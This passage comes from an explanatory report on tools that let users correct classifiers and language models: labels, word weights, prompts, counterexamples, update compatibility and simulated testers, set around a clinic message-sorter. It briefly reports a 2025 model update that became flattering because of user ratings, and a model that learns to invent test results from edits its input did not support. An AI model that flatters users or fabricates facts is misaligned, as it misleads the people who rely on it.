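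Neither group understood the effect of folder size. On questions about it, full-tool users averaged 1.8 out of 8 and label-only users 0.6, and most people in both groups got none right. EluciDebug showed folder sizes in a bar graph with every explanation, so displaying the sizes was not enough to teach most users their effect. A nurse with the same gap would not understand why a message stayed in the routine pile after she raised the importance of the word "swelling".

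The full-tool group also produced better classifiers, with an average F1 of 0.85 against 0.77. They labelled 47 messages each, compared with 182 in the label-only group, but added about 34 words, removed eight and adjusted the weights of others 18 times. Each of their corrections improved F1 by about twice as much as a label-only user's, but took longer. They averaged one correction every 17 seconds, while label-only users averaged one every ten.

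The result reversed when the researchers retrained the classifiers offline on each group's labels, using every word in the labelled messages. The label-only group's average F1 rose to 0.94, and the full-tool group's was 0.87. This result deserves as much weight as the first, because text classifiers often use most or all of the available words. Label-only users probably did better because they had supplied about four times as many labels. At equal numbers of actions, their classifiers never did better than those of the full-tool group.

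The retraining used full-tool users' labels but not the words they had added or adjusted. With a full vocabulary, their 47 labels alone did about as well (0.87) as the labels and word corrections together had done with the small one (0.85). Much of the benefit of the word corrections may therefore have come from making up for the small vocabulary, which the designers had chosen so that the explanation would be short. Participants never saw the full-vocabulary classifiers, though, so the experiment can't show how people would have corrected them.

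Word corrections have a clearer advantage when there are few examples to label. If a manufacturer recalls a drug, the clinic may have no past messages about it, but the head nurse can immediately add the drug's name to the urgent list. A tool that offers both kinds of correction should still encourage labelling. Three people with the full tool labelled nothing, whereas every label-only user labelled at least 56 messages.

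### Where users get stuck

EluciDebug's short word list was partly a response to the 2009 prototype, which let users adjust any of about 6,000 words. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) analyzes more fully how people coped with that prototype. Twenty-two students without a computer science background worked in 11 pairs to correct a program that sorted email into five folders. Working in pairs led them to talk through their reasoning, and the researchers recorded every point where they got stuck.

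In 40 minutes, the average pair got stuck 29 times and filed only 16 messages. In 40% of these cases, they could not tell which word or message to change. One pair considered "interview", "working", "scheduling" and "scientist", and rejected most of them because they could just as well belong in another folder. Another 28% of the problems concerned how a change would affect the program's other predictions, or why it had affected them. Deciding which way or how far to move the slider accounted for only 12%. Pairs got stuck as often at the end of the session as at the beginning.

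Many of the problems with side effects came from what the researchers call the popularity effect. Some participants concentrated on one folder at a time. Once that folder held many more messages than the others, the classifier had learned much more about it than about the rest, so it began to put almost everything there. A few sensible corrections could move dozens of unrelated messages. At the clinic, the routine pile would probably become the popular one, and urgent messages would end up in it.

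The largest share of participants' requests for information, about 42%, sought advice on which words to change, how far to change them, and what would happen if they did. EluciDebug later provided part of this by showing how many messages contained a word as the user typed it. Nurses might choose words more easily than these students, who were reading email from Enron, a company they had never worked for. But knowing the clinic's patients wouldn't help nurses decide how far to drag a bar.

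A slider for single words also can't express everything users know. In *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010), nine students used pen and paper to correct a program that supposedly labelled passages of interview-like transcripts. They pointed to phrases such as "Why does" and to links between passages, and sometimes said that no other label fitted. A nurse might similarly want to say that swelling matters when it follows an injection.

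The researchers then built AutoCoder, which let users highlight phrases and combinations of words as reasons for a label. Seventy-four people each tried two of its four versions. Every version listed the main reasons behind each prediction and marked the predictions that had changed. One version also showed more of the model's logic, such as words whose absence had affected a prediction. Another added information about the model's outputs, including its confidence in each label and how often it was using each one. The fullest version included all of this information.

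Only people using the version with added output information improved the classifier beyond what their label changes alone would have achieved. The average gain in F1 was 18%, but individual results ranged from 33% worse to 204% better. In the other versions, many corrections did more harm than good. The fullest version included the same output displays but did not produce this improvement, possibly because so many displays confused people. This suggests that being "complete" should not mean putting everything on the screen.

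The output displays had side effects too. One participant who saw the chart of label frequencies felt "an internal drive to want to teach the computer to be equal", which probably influenced their choice of labels. If the clinic sorter displayed such a chart, a nurse might start marking routine messages as urgent to even out the counts. The display would need a note that urgent messages are supposed to be rare.

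### Labels, written rules and prompts

With a large language model, users can also correct a classifier by describing what they want in a prompt. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting with labelling examples and writing rules. The 37 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no programming experience. They imagined running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had attracted many comments, and built filters to remove the ones they didn't want.

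Each person first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", and the researchers used these to score that person's filters. Participants then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order:

- The label tool picked the comments about which its model was least certain and asked the participant to label them.
- With the rule tool, participants listed words that a comment had to contain for the filter to remove it, and could add exceptions. The tool suggested similar words and caught variant spellings.
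- With the prompt tool, they described the unwanted comments in ordinary language and could add examples. A version of GPT-4 from 2023 then judged each comment.

The table shows the average differences between the final filters. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus labels | +0.074 | +0.205* | +0.141* | −0.003 |
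| Prompts minus rules | −0.023 | +0.232* | +0.105* | +0.001 |
| Rules minus labels | +0.097* | −0.027 | +0.036 | −0.004 |

Prompts gave the best F1 because they caught more of the unwanted comments. But accuracy was almost identical for all three tools, so the prompt filters must also have removed more comments that participants wanted to keep. The average participant wanted to remove about 35 of the 100 test comments, so a gain of 0.2 in recall means about seven more correct removals, and equal accuracy implies about seven more wrong ones. A clinic would accept seven extra false alarms to find seven more urgent patients, but someone who worries about filtering out opposing political views might not accept the same tradeoff.

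The prompt filters came within 5% of their best F1 after five minutes on average, and then mostly stopped improving. The other filters kept finding more of the unwanted comments throughout the session but never caught up with the prompt filters. Participants using prompts and rules tended to add new categories of unwanted comment. They found it harder to narrow existing categories and seldom did so, and as a result precision hardly improved.

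When participants did try to refine a prompt, they had trouble getting the model to distinguish a mild insult from a serious attack, or a threat from other comments containing the word "shoot". One complained that they had pasted an unwanted comment straight into the prompt "and it still wouldn't remove it". Many ended up imitating the other two tools, listing exact words in the prompt or adding one misclassified comment after another as examples.

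Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so the models' failures to follow clear instructions are the most dated part of these results, and the advantage of prompts could now be larger. But some of the difficulty came from the participants. Several knew which comments they disliked but couldn't put the distinction into words, and a better model would still need that information. The study also tested filters that people built from scratch in a single session, so it is only indirect evidence about correcting a model that has been running for months.

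Wang and colleagues asked participants which tool they would use in real life. No tool was significantly more popular than the others, even though prompts had performed best.

### Correction by narrated demonstration

Some corrections are hard to express in any of these forms because they involve where and when to move. *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that people teach by acting out a task and talking about it. Twenty experienced soccer players wore headsets that placed virtual players around them on a real lawn. Each demonstrated a tactic, such as luring a defender away from a teammate, and explained it aloud. A model that processes images and text then wrote a program for a virtual player to follow.

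To explain what it had learned, the system drew a flow chart of the program's decisions and had the virtual player perform the tactic while narrating its reasons. The user could pause the performance, mark a spot on the field and say, for example, that the player should move further to the side. The model then revised the program, so users never had to read code.

Participants scored the first versions at 70% for correct behaviour, using a checklist they had seen before teaching. The flow charts contained 77% of the steps and links in the charts that participants drew themselves. Sixteen of the 20 participants then gave one round of feedback, three gave two rounds and one gave none. The flow charts' completeness rose by an average of 16.7 percentage points among the 12 people in that analysis. Correctness rose by 6.9 points among 18 people, but this increase was not statistically significant.

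Seven of the 20 participants saw no improvement on either measure, although 18 of the 20 said that correcting the system was easy. In four of the seven cases, the program was waiting for a condition that never came true, and the system couldn't show the user which one. Two people wanted the player to run in a curve, which was not among the system's available movements. Two failures occurred because the model no longer had the recording of the original lesson when it made the repair. One participant ended their feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model treated this as an instruction and cut the program short.

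These failures go against the principles of explanatory debugging. The explanation omitted the blocked condition, so it was incomplete where users most needed it. The system also invited users to make a correction that it couldn't apply. The evidence is limited, though, because the study tested only one short round of feedback. It also didn't compare the system with typed instructions or with demonstration alone, so it can't show that combining speech and movement works better than using either one.

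### What speaks for each form of correction

Labelling suits a nurse who can recognise an urgent message but can't define what makes it urgent. Wang and colleagues' participants found labelling easiest when their preferences were intuitive, and the retrained classifiers in the EluciDebug experiment show how accurate a model can become with enough labels. But a label doesn't explain why the person chose it. One participant worried that if all the unwanted comments happened to mention Texas, the filter would learn to remove comments about Texas.

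Rules and word weights suit someone who knows exactly which term matters. One of Wang's participants would write rules only to avoid a particular distressing event, such as a bombing. The clinic's temporary rule for flu-clinic questions is similar. A nurse can predict what a written rule will do, which matters if she has to justify it to a colleague. But neither rules nor word weights can handle words whose meaning depends on context.

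A prompt is the quickest way to state a general policy, such as "treat any new symptom after a procedure as urgent". This prompt covers messages about numbness or fever without listing those words. But when the result is wrong, a nurse sorting messages may not know which part of the prompt to change. Demonstration justifies its extra equipment when the task involves movement or timing, but it is little help for sorting text.

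A tool can also turn one form of correction into another. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026), a system received the right answers to 299 questions about clinical trials and wrote 24 small reusable programs from them. On 1,201 new questions, F1 for the values it had to work out rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. The researchers took the corrections from an answer key, and clinicians' corrections would probably be less consistent. The same approach would let nurses using the sorter label messages as usual while the software proposed a written rule for a senior nurse to approve.

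Adding labelled examples to a prompt is simpler, but wrong labels can greatly reduce accuracy. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports that five examples per class usually added about two to four points of accuracy. When a prompt had three correctly labelled examples, changing one to the wrong label lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and changing all three lowered it by 38.2 points. If the clinic adds its nurses' past corrections to a prompt, someone should check them first, particularly any on which two nurses disagreed.

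## Applying corrections without making the model worse

Even a correct label can make a model worse, depending on how the software uses it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni divide the methods for updating a model from feedback into three groups: adjusting the model's parameters directly, changing the training data, and changing how the model trains. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine its output, such as the weight of a word.

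### Three ways to use a correction

Adjusting parameters directly works only if individual parameters mean something to the user. Naive Bayes and logistic regression meet this condition when their features are words, because each word has its own weight. In EluciDebug, for example, users dragged bars to change pseudo-counts. Software can also translate a simpler judgment into a new weight. In one system that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe, a person indicated which class a word supported, and the software raised the word's weight for that class by 20% and lowered it for the other class by 20%. This gave good results, though it's unclear whether 20% is the best amount.

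When a user changes a word's weight, they see the effect at once because the model doesn't need to retrain. But the new weight also applies to every other message with that word, so Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni want the tool to recalculate its scores, predictions and explanations after each adjustment.

Changing the training data works with any model that learns from examples, including neural networks whose parameters nobody can interpret. A team can fix wrong labels, delete misleading words from the training texts or add new examples. The effect appears only after retraining, which might take seconds for a small word-based classifier and all night for a large model. One new label among thousands may make no visible difference. A wrong label stays in the data and affects every later version of the model.

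Constraining the retraining leaves the examples alone and changes what the training process rewards. Training normally reduces a model's errors on labelled examples. Developers can add a penalty for relying on anything the user marked as irrelevant:

total penalty = label errors + λ × reliance on the marked features

The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the correction gets relative to the labels. If λ is too small, the correction has no effect, and if it is too large, the model fits the correction at the expense of the labels. In a neural network, software can measure reliance on the marked pixels by calculating how much the output would change if those pixels changed slightly. This requires access to the training code, which a clinic that rents its model usually lacks, and a model that permits the calculation. The user again has to wait for retraining. Some tools use a hard constraint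 instead. FIND, a debugging tool for text classifiers, switches off the internal features that people judge irrelevant and retrains the model on the rest. If those people were wrong, later data cannot restore the feature.

In their 2021 survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni knew of no study that tested which technique suits which task or model. A team's choice therefore depends largely on what access it has and how long its users can wait. Teso and colleagues also list methods that leave the model unchanged and apply the user's rule to its output. These methods suit the temporary rule about flu-clinic questions, because deleting the rule removes its whole effect.

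### How CAIPI turns a marked word into training examples

A model can give the right label for a bad reason, and then there is no wrong label to correct. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, designed a method called CAIPI for this case. It changes the training data as follows:

1. The software picks an unlabelled example, typically one on which the model is uncertain.
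2. It shows the user the predicted label and the words or image regions that most affected the prediction.
3. If the label is wrong, the user supplies the right one. If the label is right but the explanation includes something irrelevant, the user marks that part.
4. For each marked part, the software makes a fixed number of copies of the example, changes the marked part in each copy, and keeps the label. These copies are called counterexamples.
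5. The software adds the example and its counterexamples to the training data and retrains the model.

Suppose the sorter correctly labels "My knee has been swelling since Tuesday" as urgent, but "Tuesday" is near the top of its word list. The nurse marks "Tuesday". If the software makes three copies per marked word, it might add one with "Monday", one with "Friday" and one with no day, all labelled urgent.

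The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Write w for the weights and x₁ and x₂ for two of the copies. If training gives both copies the same score, then

w · x₁ = w · x₂, so w · (x₁ − x₂) = 0

The copies differ only in the day, so if they all get the same score, "Monday" and "Friday" must have equal weight. If one copy has no day, that weight must be zero. Training only approximates this, because the copies don't end up with exactly the same score.

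Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on 70,000 small pictures of clothing. The shade of a square in one corner indicated the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained without corrections got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one counterexample per training picture raised this to 82%, and adding five raised it to 86%. Penalizing the network for relying on the square worked about as well (85%). A program supplied the corrections, so they always identified the right region. With one counterexample, accuracy on the training data fell from 98% to 94% because the shortcut no longer worked. A team that judged the update by training accuracy would therefore have rejected it, despite the large improvement on the test pictures.

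The method works better with some models than with others. On another image task, two rules fitted the labels equally well, and the corrections were meant to steer the model towards one of them. The corrections worked on a classifier designed to use few features, but had little effect on a similar one that spreads its weight over many features.

Changing a word in a text can also change its correct label. If the software replaces "Tuesday" with "last year", the message about the knee may no longer be urgent, but the copy still has the urgent label. Someone should read a sample of the counterexamples before the model learns from them. Teso and Kersting suggest giving counterexamples less weight when the people marking words may be unreliable.

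### When sensible corrections don't add up

A nurse who corrects one message or word at a time sees little of what the model does elsewhere. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) tested whether a series of such changes improves a model. The 25 participants had all taken a machine-learning course or built models. Each worked on a classifier, trained on 400 film reviews, that used about 6,460 words and short phrases to judge whether a review was positive or negative.

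The tool showed each participant 56 of the most informative words or phrases, one at a time, with snippets of reviews that contained them. For each one, it also showed the model's F1 scores with and without it. The participant kept or removed the word or phrase, and the tool retrained the model before showing the next one.

Those F1 scores came from 100 development reviews, which were set aside to guide the changes. The researchers kept another 2,500 test reviews out of the process. Participants removed 28 words on average. F1 on the development reviews, the score shown on screen, rose from 0.767 to 0.807, but F1 on the test reviews fell from 0.774 to 0.763. That fall could easily be chance (p = 0.230), so the safest reading is that the corrections did not improve the model.

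The small development set probably explains much of this. With 100 reviews, one changed prediction moves accuracy by a percentage point, so removing a word can raise the score because of one or two unusual reviews. Each participant makes 56 decisions and could be misled this way in any of them. Participants also gave the emotional strength of a word about three times as much weight as the score. But someone who knows that "awful" is a negative word still can't tell from that whether a model with thousands of other features needs it.

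Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations with programs that chose words by emotional strength, by score, or by the mixture their participants had used. None of these strategies reliably improved the models overall, but editing features tended to help with 500 labelled examples, made no reliable difference with 1,000, and tended to hurt with 5,000. Like the EluciDebug results, this favours word corrections in the sorter's first weeks or on a new topic, and labels after that.

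The researchers limit their conclusion to adding and removing features in text classifiers. Their participants also got no explanation of how the model worked, and an explanation might have helped them make better choices. The researchers suggest treating a user's decision as uncertain evidence instead of a command, and returning to an earlier version of the model when corrections conflict. The first suggestion goes against the principle that a tool should always honour corrections. A tool that gives a correction only partial weight should at least show how much effect it had.

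### Why a more accurate update can still hurt

Nurses learn from experience which of the sorter's labels they can rely on, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update can raise a model's accuracy and still lower the performance of the person and the model working together. They measured this risk by compatibility, the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right.

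Suppose the old sorter is right on 80 of 100 messages and the new one on 85.

| | New sorter right | New sorter wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old sorter right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old sorter wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Compatibility is 70/80, or 0.875. The update fixed 15 errors and introduced ten.

Suppose a nurse knows exactly which kinds of message the old sorter gets wrong, and sorts those 20 herself without mistakes. All 100 messages reach the right pile. After the update, she still checks the same 20 and trusts the other 80, of which the new sorter gets ten wrong. Only 90 messages now reach the right pile, although the sorter has become more accurate. She may eventually learn where the new errors are, but until then some patients' messages will keep going to the wrong pile.

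Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining doesn't produce compatible updates, and proposed an extra penalty:

total penalty = ordinary errors + λ × errors on cases the old model got right

A larger λ makes the update more compatible but can reduce its accuracy somewhat, so developers can train several versions and compare them. The most compatible version isn't always the best. If the old sorter was right only because it relied on "Tuesday", choosing that version may preserve the shortcut that a nurse has just corrected.

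One compatibility figure can also hide differences between users. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* that an update can improve a system and still hurt its performance for individual users, and they tailor the balance between compatibility and accuracy to each person. At the clinic, the ten new errors might all affect the nurse who handles messages after surgery.

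### Conflicting corrections, and whose model it is

When two nurses label the same kind of message differently, the clinic should find out why before it retrains the sorter. If one of them misread the message, she can undo her correction. If they disagree about policy, such as whether a refill request on a Friday afternoon is urgent, a senior nurse should decide and record the decision as a rule, because counting corrections would favour whoever corrects most often. Both nurses may also be right because they look after different patients, in which case the sorter needs the team each message is for as an input.

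Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend relying on collective feedback more than individual feedback. The clinic could hold back a correction until a second nurse agrees with it. This would catch slips, but it would delay a good correction about a new danger, such as a recalled drug. Even agreement among many users isn't always a safe guide. User ratings contributed to a 2025 OpenAI update that made its model flattering.

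A personal model for each nurse avoids most conflicts and can follow all of her corrections without affecting anyone else. However, it learns from far fewer corrections, and the same message could be marked urgent for one nurse and routine for another, so the clinic should share one model of urgency. Personal models make more sense for preferences that don't affect safety, such as the tone of a drafted reply.

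### Updating language models from corrections

Developers increasingly want to train language models on the corrections people make during normal use. These corrections contain information that a model can't easily produce by itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions that models made with and without a user's feedback, and finds that with feedback, a larger share of the changes were to content rather than style.

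When a nurse edits a reply drafted by a model, developers can use the edit to train the model in three ways, which *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses together. They can teach it to imitate the edited text, teach it to prefer the edited text to its own draft, or treat the amount of editing as a measure of how bad the draft was.

All three can go wrong if the nurse knew something the model didn't. Suppose she adds "your blood test was normal" to a reply after looking up the result, which the software never received. A model trained to imitate her may learn to invent test results. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined clinicians' edits to notes drafted by a commercial product, covering 30,000 patient encounters. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support.

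Those notes are private, so the researchers built a public test from hospital records. Three small language models drafted summaries of hospital stays, and a stronger model edited the drafts to match what clinicians had written. Training on the raw edits brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' but made them less faithful to the records. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

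The researchers then reversed every unsupported edit before training, which kept much of the improvement and largely prevented the loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight cases, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on unfiltered edits. But in nine, they judged the summary from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well supported as the original model's. The edits were partly artificial, so the size of the benefit in a working clinic is uncertain.

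Jeong and colleagues also tried to separate "global" edits, which would improve the model for everyone, from "personal" ones, which reflect one clinician's style. Their automatic tagger agreed with experts on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on just 16. A tool can avoid some of this guesswork by asking the nurse whether her change should apply to this reply, all her replies, or everyone's.

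Scope also matters in conversation. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each feedback message into parts and sort them into three groups: fixes that every good answer needs, such as a factual correction; refinements that suit some answers, such as a request for a kitchen analogy; and parts that contain nothing to learn, such as an unrelated request for a poem. In real conversations, about 38% of the parts fell into the last group.

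SLIFT trains two adapters, which are small sets of added weights that leave the original model unchanged. One adapter learns the fixes and writes a default answer. The other decides whether that answer needs a refinement. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, one model scored 49.8 before training, 51.1 when a single adapter learned both fixes and refinements, and 53.2 with two adapters. Learning when to leave the default answer alone was important. Removing the training examples in which that answer needed no refinement lowered the model's score on a separate test of following instructions from 69.7% to 57.6%.

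### Checks before an update goes live

The clinic should use its 500 held-out messages only to decide whether to accept finished updates. Any score that nurses see while they make corrections should come from other messages, or they will repeat the mistake in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Even a good test set becomes less reliable as people keep choosing updates that happen to score well on it, so the clinic should regularly add recent messages.

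The clinic needs more than one score to judge an update. The current sorter gets 470 of the 500 messages right and finds 40 of the 50 urgent ones. An update with a compatibility of 0.98 would get about nine of those 470 wrong, and all nine could be urgent messages that the current sorter finds. The clinic should therefore calculate recall and compatibility separately for urgent messages, and a nurse should read every urgent message that the update newly misses. For software that drafts replies, someone also has to check whether the patient's record supports each statement, because a draft can read like a nurse's writing and still be false.

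The clinic can preview which messages would change piles by running the new version on last week's messages without acting on its output. This preview covers cases missing from the test set, such as messages about this month's new medication. The list should start with messages that would move from urgent to routine.

The clinic needs to be able to undo either a whole update or a single correction. It must keep a copy of the previous model so that it can restore it within minutes if an update turns out badly. If only one correction was wrong, the steps depend on how the software applied it. If the software adjusted a weight directly, it restores the old weight. If it changed the training data, it deletes the correction and any counterexamples made from it, then retrains. If it added a constraint, it removes the constraint and retrains.

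All of this requires a record of who made each correction, when and why, what it changed, whom it was meant to affect, and which model version first included it. Suppose the sorter retrains on 60 corrections overnight and starts missing messages about fever. With a record, a developer can retrain with half of the corrections, see whether the problem remains, and keep narrowing the search. Sometimes the problem will come from a combination of corrections that were each reasonable.

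## Choosing who tests the tool: simulated users, crowd workers or intended users

An update can't be checked until someone has supplied corrections, so the clinic has to decide who will do that before the sorter goes live. It could write a program that corrects the sorter overnight, pay crowd workers to try it, or take nurses away from their patients for an afternoon. The program costs almost nothing to run again, but its corrections may be very different from a nurse's.

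### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by how close the people and the task come to real use. The levels were meant for explanations but suit correction tools equally well.

| Level | People and task | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | No people. A formal measure stands in for them. | A script corrects the sorter, and the team measures F1 on held-out messages. |
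| Human-grounded | People without special expertise do a simplified task. | Crowd workers sort invented messages about everyday matters. |
| Application-grounded | People who know the work do the real task, or part of it. | Nurses sort and correct realistic messages from patients. |

Some researchers argue that the evaluation should match the claim. A team can use a script that simulates users to support a claim that its update method needs fewer labels, but not a claim that nurses will miss fewer infections.

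Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend tests without people when earlier experiments with people have validated the measure, when the method is still immature, or when experimenting on people would be unethical. Most work with simulated users can be justified only by the method's immaturity, since validation would require a comparison with real users. Tests with lay people suit general questions, such as which explanations people can follow under time pressure. Tests with experts cost the most but give the strongest evidence, because they measure how well the tool serves its intended purpose. These tests can use a shortened version of the expert's job. A test in which a nurse sorts 60 invented messages in a quiet room still belongs to the strongest category, though it gives weaker evidence than a test during a normal shift.

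### How researchers build a simulated user

A script that corrects a model needs an answer key. Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI, their method of turning marked words into training examples, on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. They built the key with feature selection, a statistical procedure that picked out about a fifth of the words as the most useful for predicting the label. The script reported any other word in the classifier's explanation as a mistake. Throughout training, the explanations matched the key more closely with these corrections than without them.

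This is a fair test of whether CAIPI can pass a correction on to the model, but the answer key has a weakness. Feature selection favours any word that predicts the label, even by coincidence. Suppose most urgent messages in the clinic's data came from patients of one Dr Moore. Feature selection would probably mark "Moore" as relevant, so the script would not correct the model for relying on the name, though any nurse would.

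Teso and Kersting also assumed that every correction was right and that none was missing. They acknowledge that real corrections may be incomplete or noisy, especially from non-experts. To study trust, they gave a questionnaire to 17 students instead of using a script.

Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) is the source of the earlier example, in which researchers flipped 10% of the labels and a script restored the original ones. The experiment tested which examples a simulated person should inspect first. Influence functions estimate how much each training example affects the model's predictions. Starting with the most influential examples repaired the data in fewer checks than starting with those the model fitted worst or choosing at random. The researchers repeated the experiment 40 times with different flips.

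Assuming that the inspector makes no mistakes does little harm in this comparison, because the same inspector works through all three lists. The assumption would matter if the most influential examples were also the hardest to judge, since a nurse might then make most of her mistakes at the top of the recommended list.

Random flips may also be easier to find than real labelling errors, because nurses' errors would probably cluster in ambiguous messages, where a wrong label looks much like a right one. How easily random flips can be found also depends on the data. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), a similar method caught almost 90% of the flipped labels on handwritten digits while flagging only 0.40% of the others, but it separated flipped from unflipped labels less clearly on chest X-rays.

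### What a perfect user hides

In an invented example, the sorter labels 200 messages and gets 40 wrong. A perfect simulated user reads all 200 and fixes all 40 errors. A nurse has time to check 60 messages, which contain 12 errors. She notices nine of them, and she also changes two labels that were correct.

| | Perfect simulated user | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Messages checked | 200 | 60 |
| Errors among them | 40 | 12 |
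| Errors fixed | 40 | 9 |
| Correct labels changed by mistake | 0 | 2 |
| Errors left in all 200 messages | 0 | 33 |
| Labels now correct | 100% | 83.5% |

The sorter started at 80% accuracy, and the nurse's corrections raised that by 3.5 percentage points, not the 20 the simulation predicted. Of the 33 remaining errors, she overlooked three and introduced two. The other 28 were in messages she never opened. Training her to judge messages better would therefore help less than choosing more carefully which 60 she reads.

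The difference also affects retraining. The simulated user supplies 40 corrections, all right, while the nurse supplies 11, of which two (18%) are wrong. If the software also treats every label she left alone as confirmed, it will train on the three errors she overlooked and the 28 she never saw. Testing with a perfect simulated user would not reveal this fault, because that user corrects every error. To avoid confirming labels she never saw, the tool needs to record which messages she read.

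A team can make the script more realistic by giving it her error rates. It would detect 75% of errors (9 of 12), overturn about 4% of correct labels (2 of 48) and stop after 60 messages. The team could then vary these rates to find those at which corrections start to make the sorter worse. But the team has to watch some nurses to get the rates. A script that makes mistakes at random also won't show the effect of mistakes that nurses share, such as overlooking the same unusual symptom.

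### Language models as simulated users

Language models can write corrections in ordinary words, so they can stand in for users of tools that a simple script couldn't operate. *TellOnce*, which studied corrections to coding agents, based its simulated users on three written profiles. Each profile listed a person's preferences, when each one applied and any exceptions. A language model compared the agent's behaviour with the profile, decided whether to object and wrote the feedback.

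Zhou and colleagues checked this procedure against five AI researchers, using 790 moments from the researchers' work with agents. The researchers had issued a correction at 357 of these moments, and the simulator objected at 95% of those and stayed silent at 94% of the rest. However, its feedback recovered only 67% of the preferences that the researchers had expressed, so it was much better at predicting when a person would object than what they wanted. Predicting what users want matters more for a correction tool, because the software stores what the user asked for.

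*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which a simulated customer asks an AI agent to change a flight or return a purchase. The researchers had 451 people play the customer, then put 31 language models in the same role. They scored each simulator's similarity to people from 0 to 100, based on how the customers behaved, how often the agent succeeded and how the customers rated it. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulators.

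The simulated users were easier for the agent to deal with than people were. They tended to supply every detail at once and seldom blamed the agent when it failed. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Nearly half of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Similarly, a simulated nurse would explain that swelling after an injection can be a sign of infection, while a real nurse might just type "no, urgent".

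Newer models now exist, but better models may not solve the problem. In the study, more capable models did not reliably behave more like people. When the team prompted one model to act more like the people they had observed, some of its behaviors became more lifelike, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The gap between simulated and real users also depends on who the real users are. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of the shopping tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. For Americans, the agent's success rate differed from the simulated rate by an average of 15.1 percentage points across six levels of difficulty. The average difference was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American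 English (39.4% against 50.6%). In a separate test on all 115 shopping tasks, changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's success with Americans on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On tasks where the agent had failed every time with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks with a 60% simulated success rate, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with Americans. Part of this pattern could be an artefact of how the researchers grouped the tasks. They used the results of five simulated runs and then compared people with those same results, so a task that failed five times partly through bad luck would look harder than it was. The grouping can't easily explain the difference between the two groups of Americans, because both drew from the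 same tasks.

Simulators do better at ranking systems than at predicting how well each will perform. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowd workers used nine AI assistants for mathematics tutoring or writing. They then compared the assistants' ranking in simulated conversations with their ranking by people's ratings, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. A simulator given only the task and some background scored 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding a detailed profile of each user raised these scores to 0.77 and 0.70, at under 3% of the cost of human evaluation.

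A language model extracted the profiles from the same people's real conversations, noting their typical message length and how they gave feedback. A clinic with no recordings of nurses correcting a sorter can't write profiles like these, so it would need to record some real nurses before it could simulate others.

*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reran 12 published studies of human behaviour using language models as participants and found limited, inconsistent agreement with the original results. Using larger models or simple combinations of models did not reliably improve the agreement. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to judge explanations, treats the results as an approximation that can justify running a study with people.

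Simulated users don't need to be as realistic when they are only used to rehearse a study. In *UXAgent* (2025), 60 simulated users worked through a shopping website, and five usability researchers examined the recordings as if they were running the study. The researchers found the behaviour "not like real humans" because it was so detailed, but still considered it very helpful for improving the study's design. The clinic could use simulated nurses to find a broken button or a confusing task before any real nurse gives up an afternoon.

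To keep most of the savings from simulation, Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing systems broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds. The people in their own study were crowd workers playing customers, so a ranking that holds for them might not hold for nurses.

### Crowd workers and the quality of their answers

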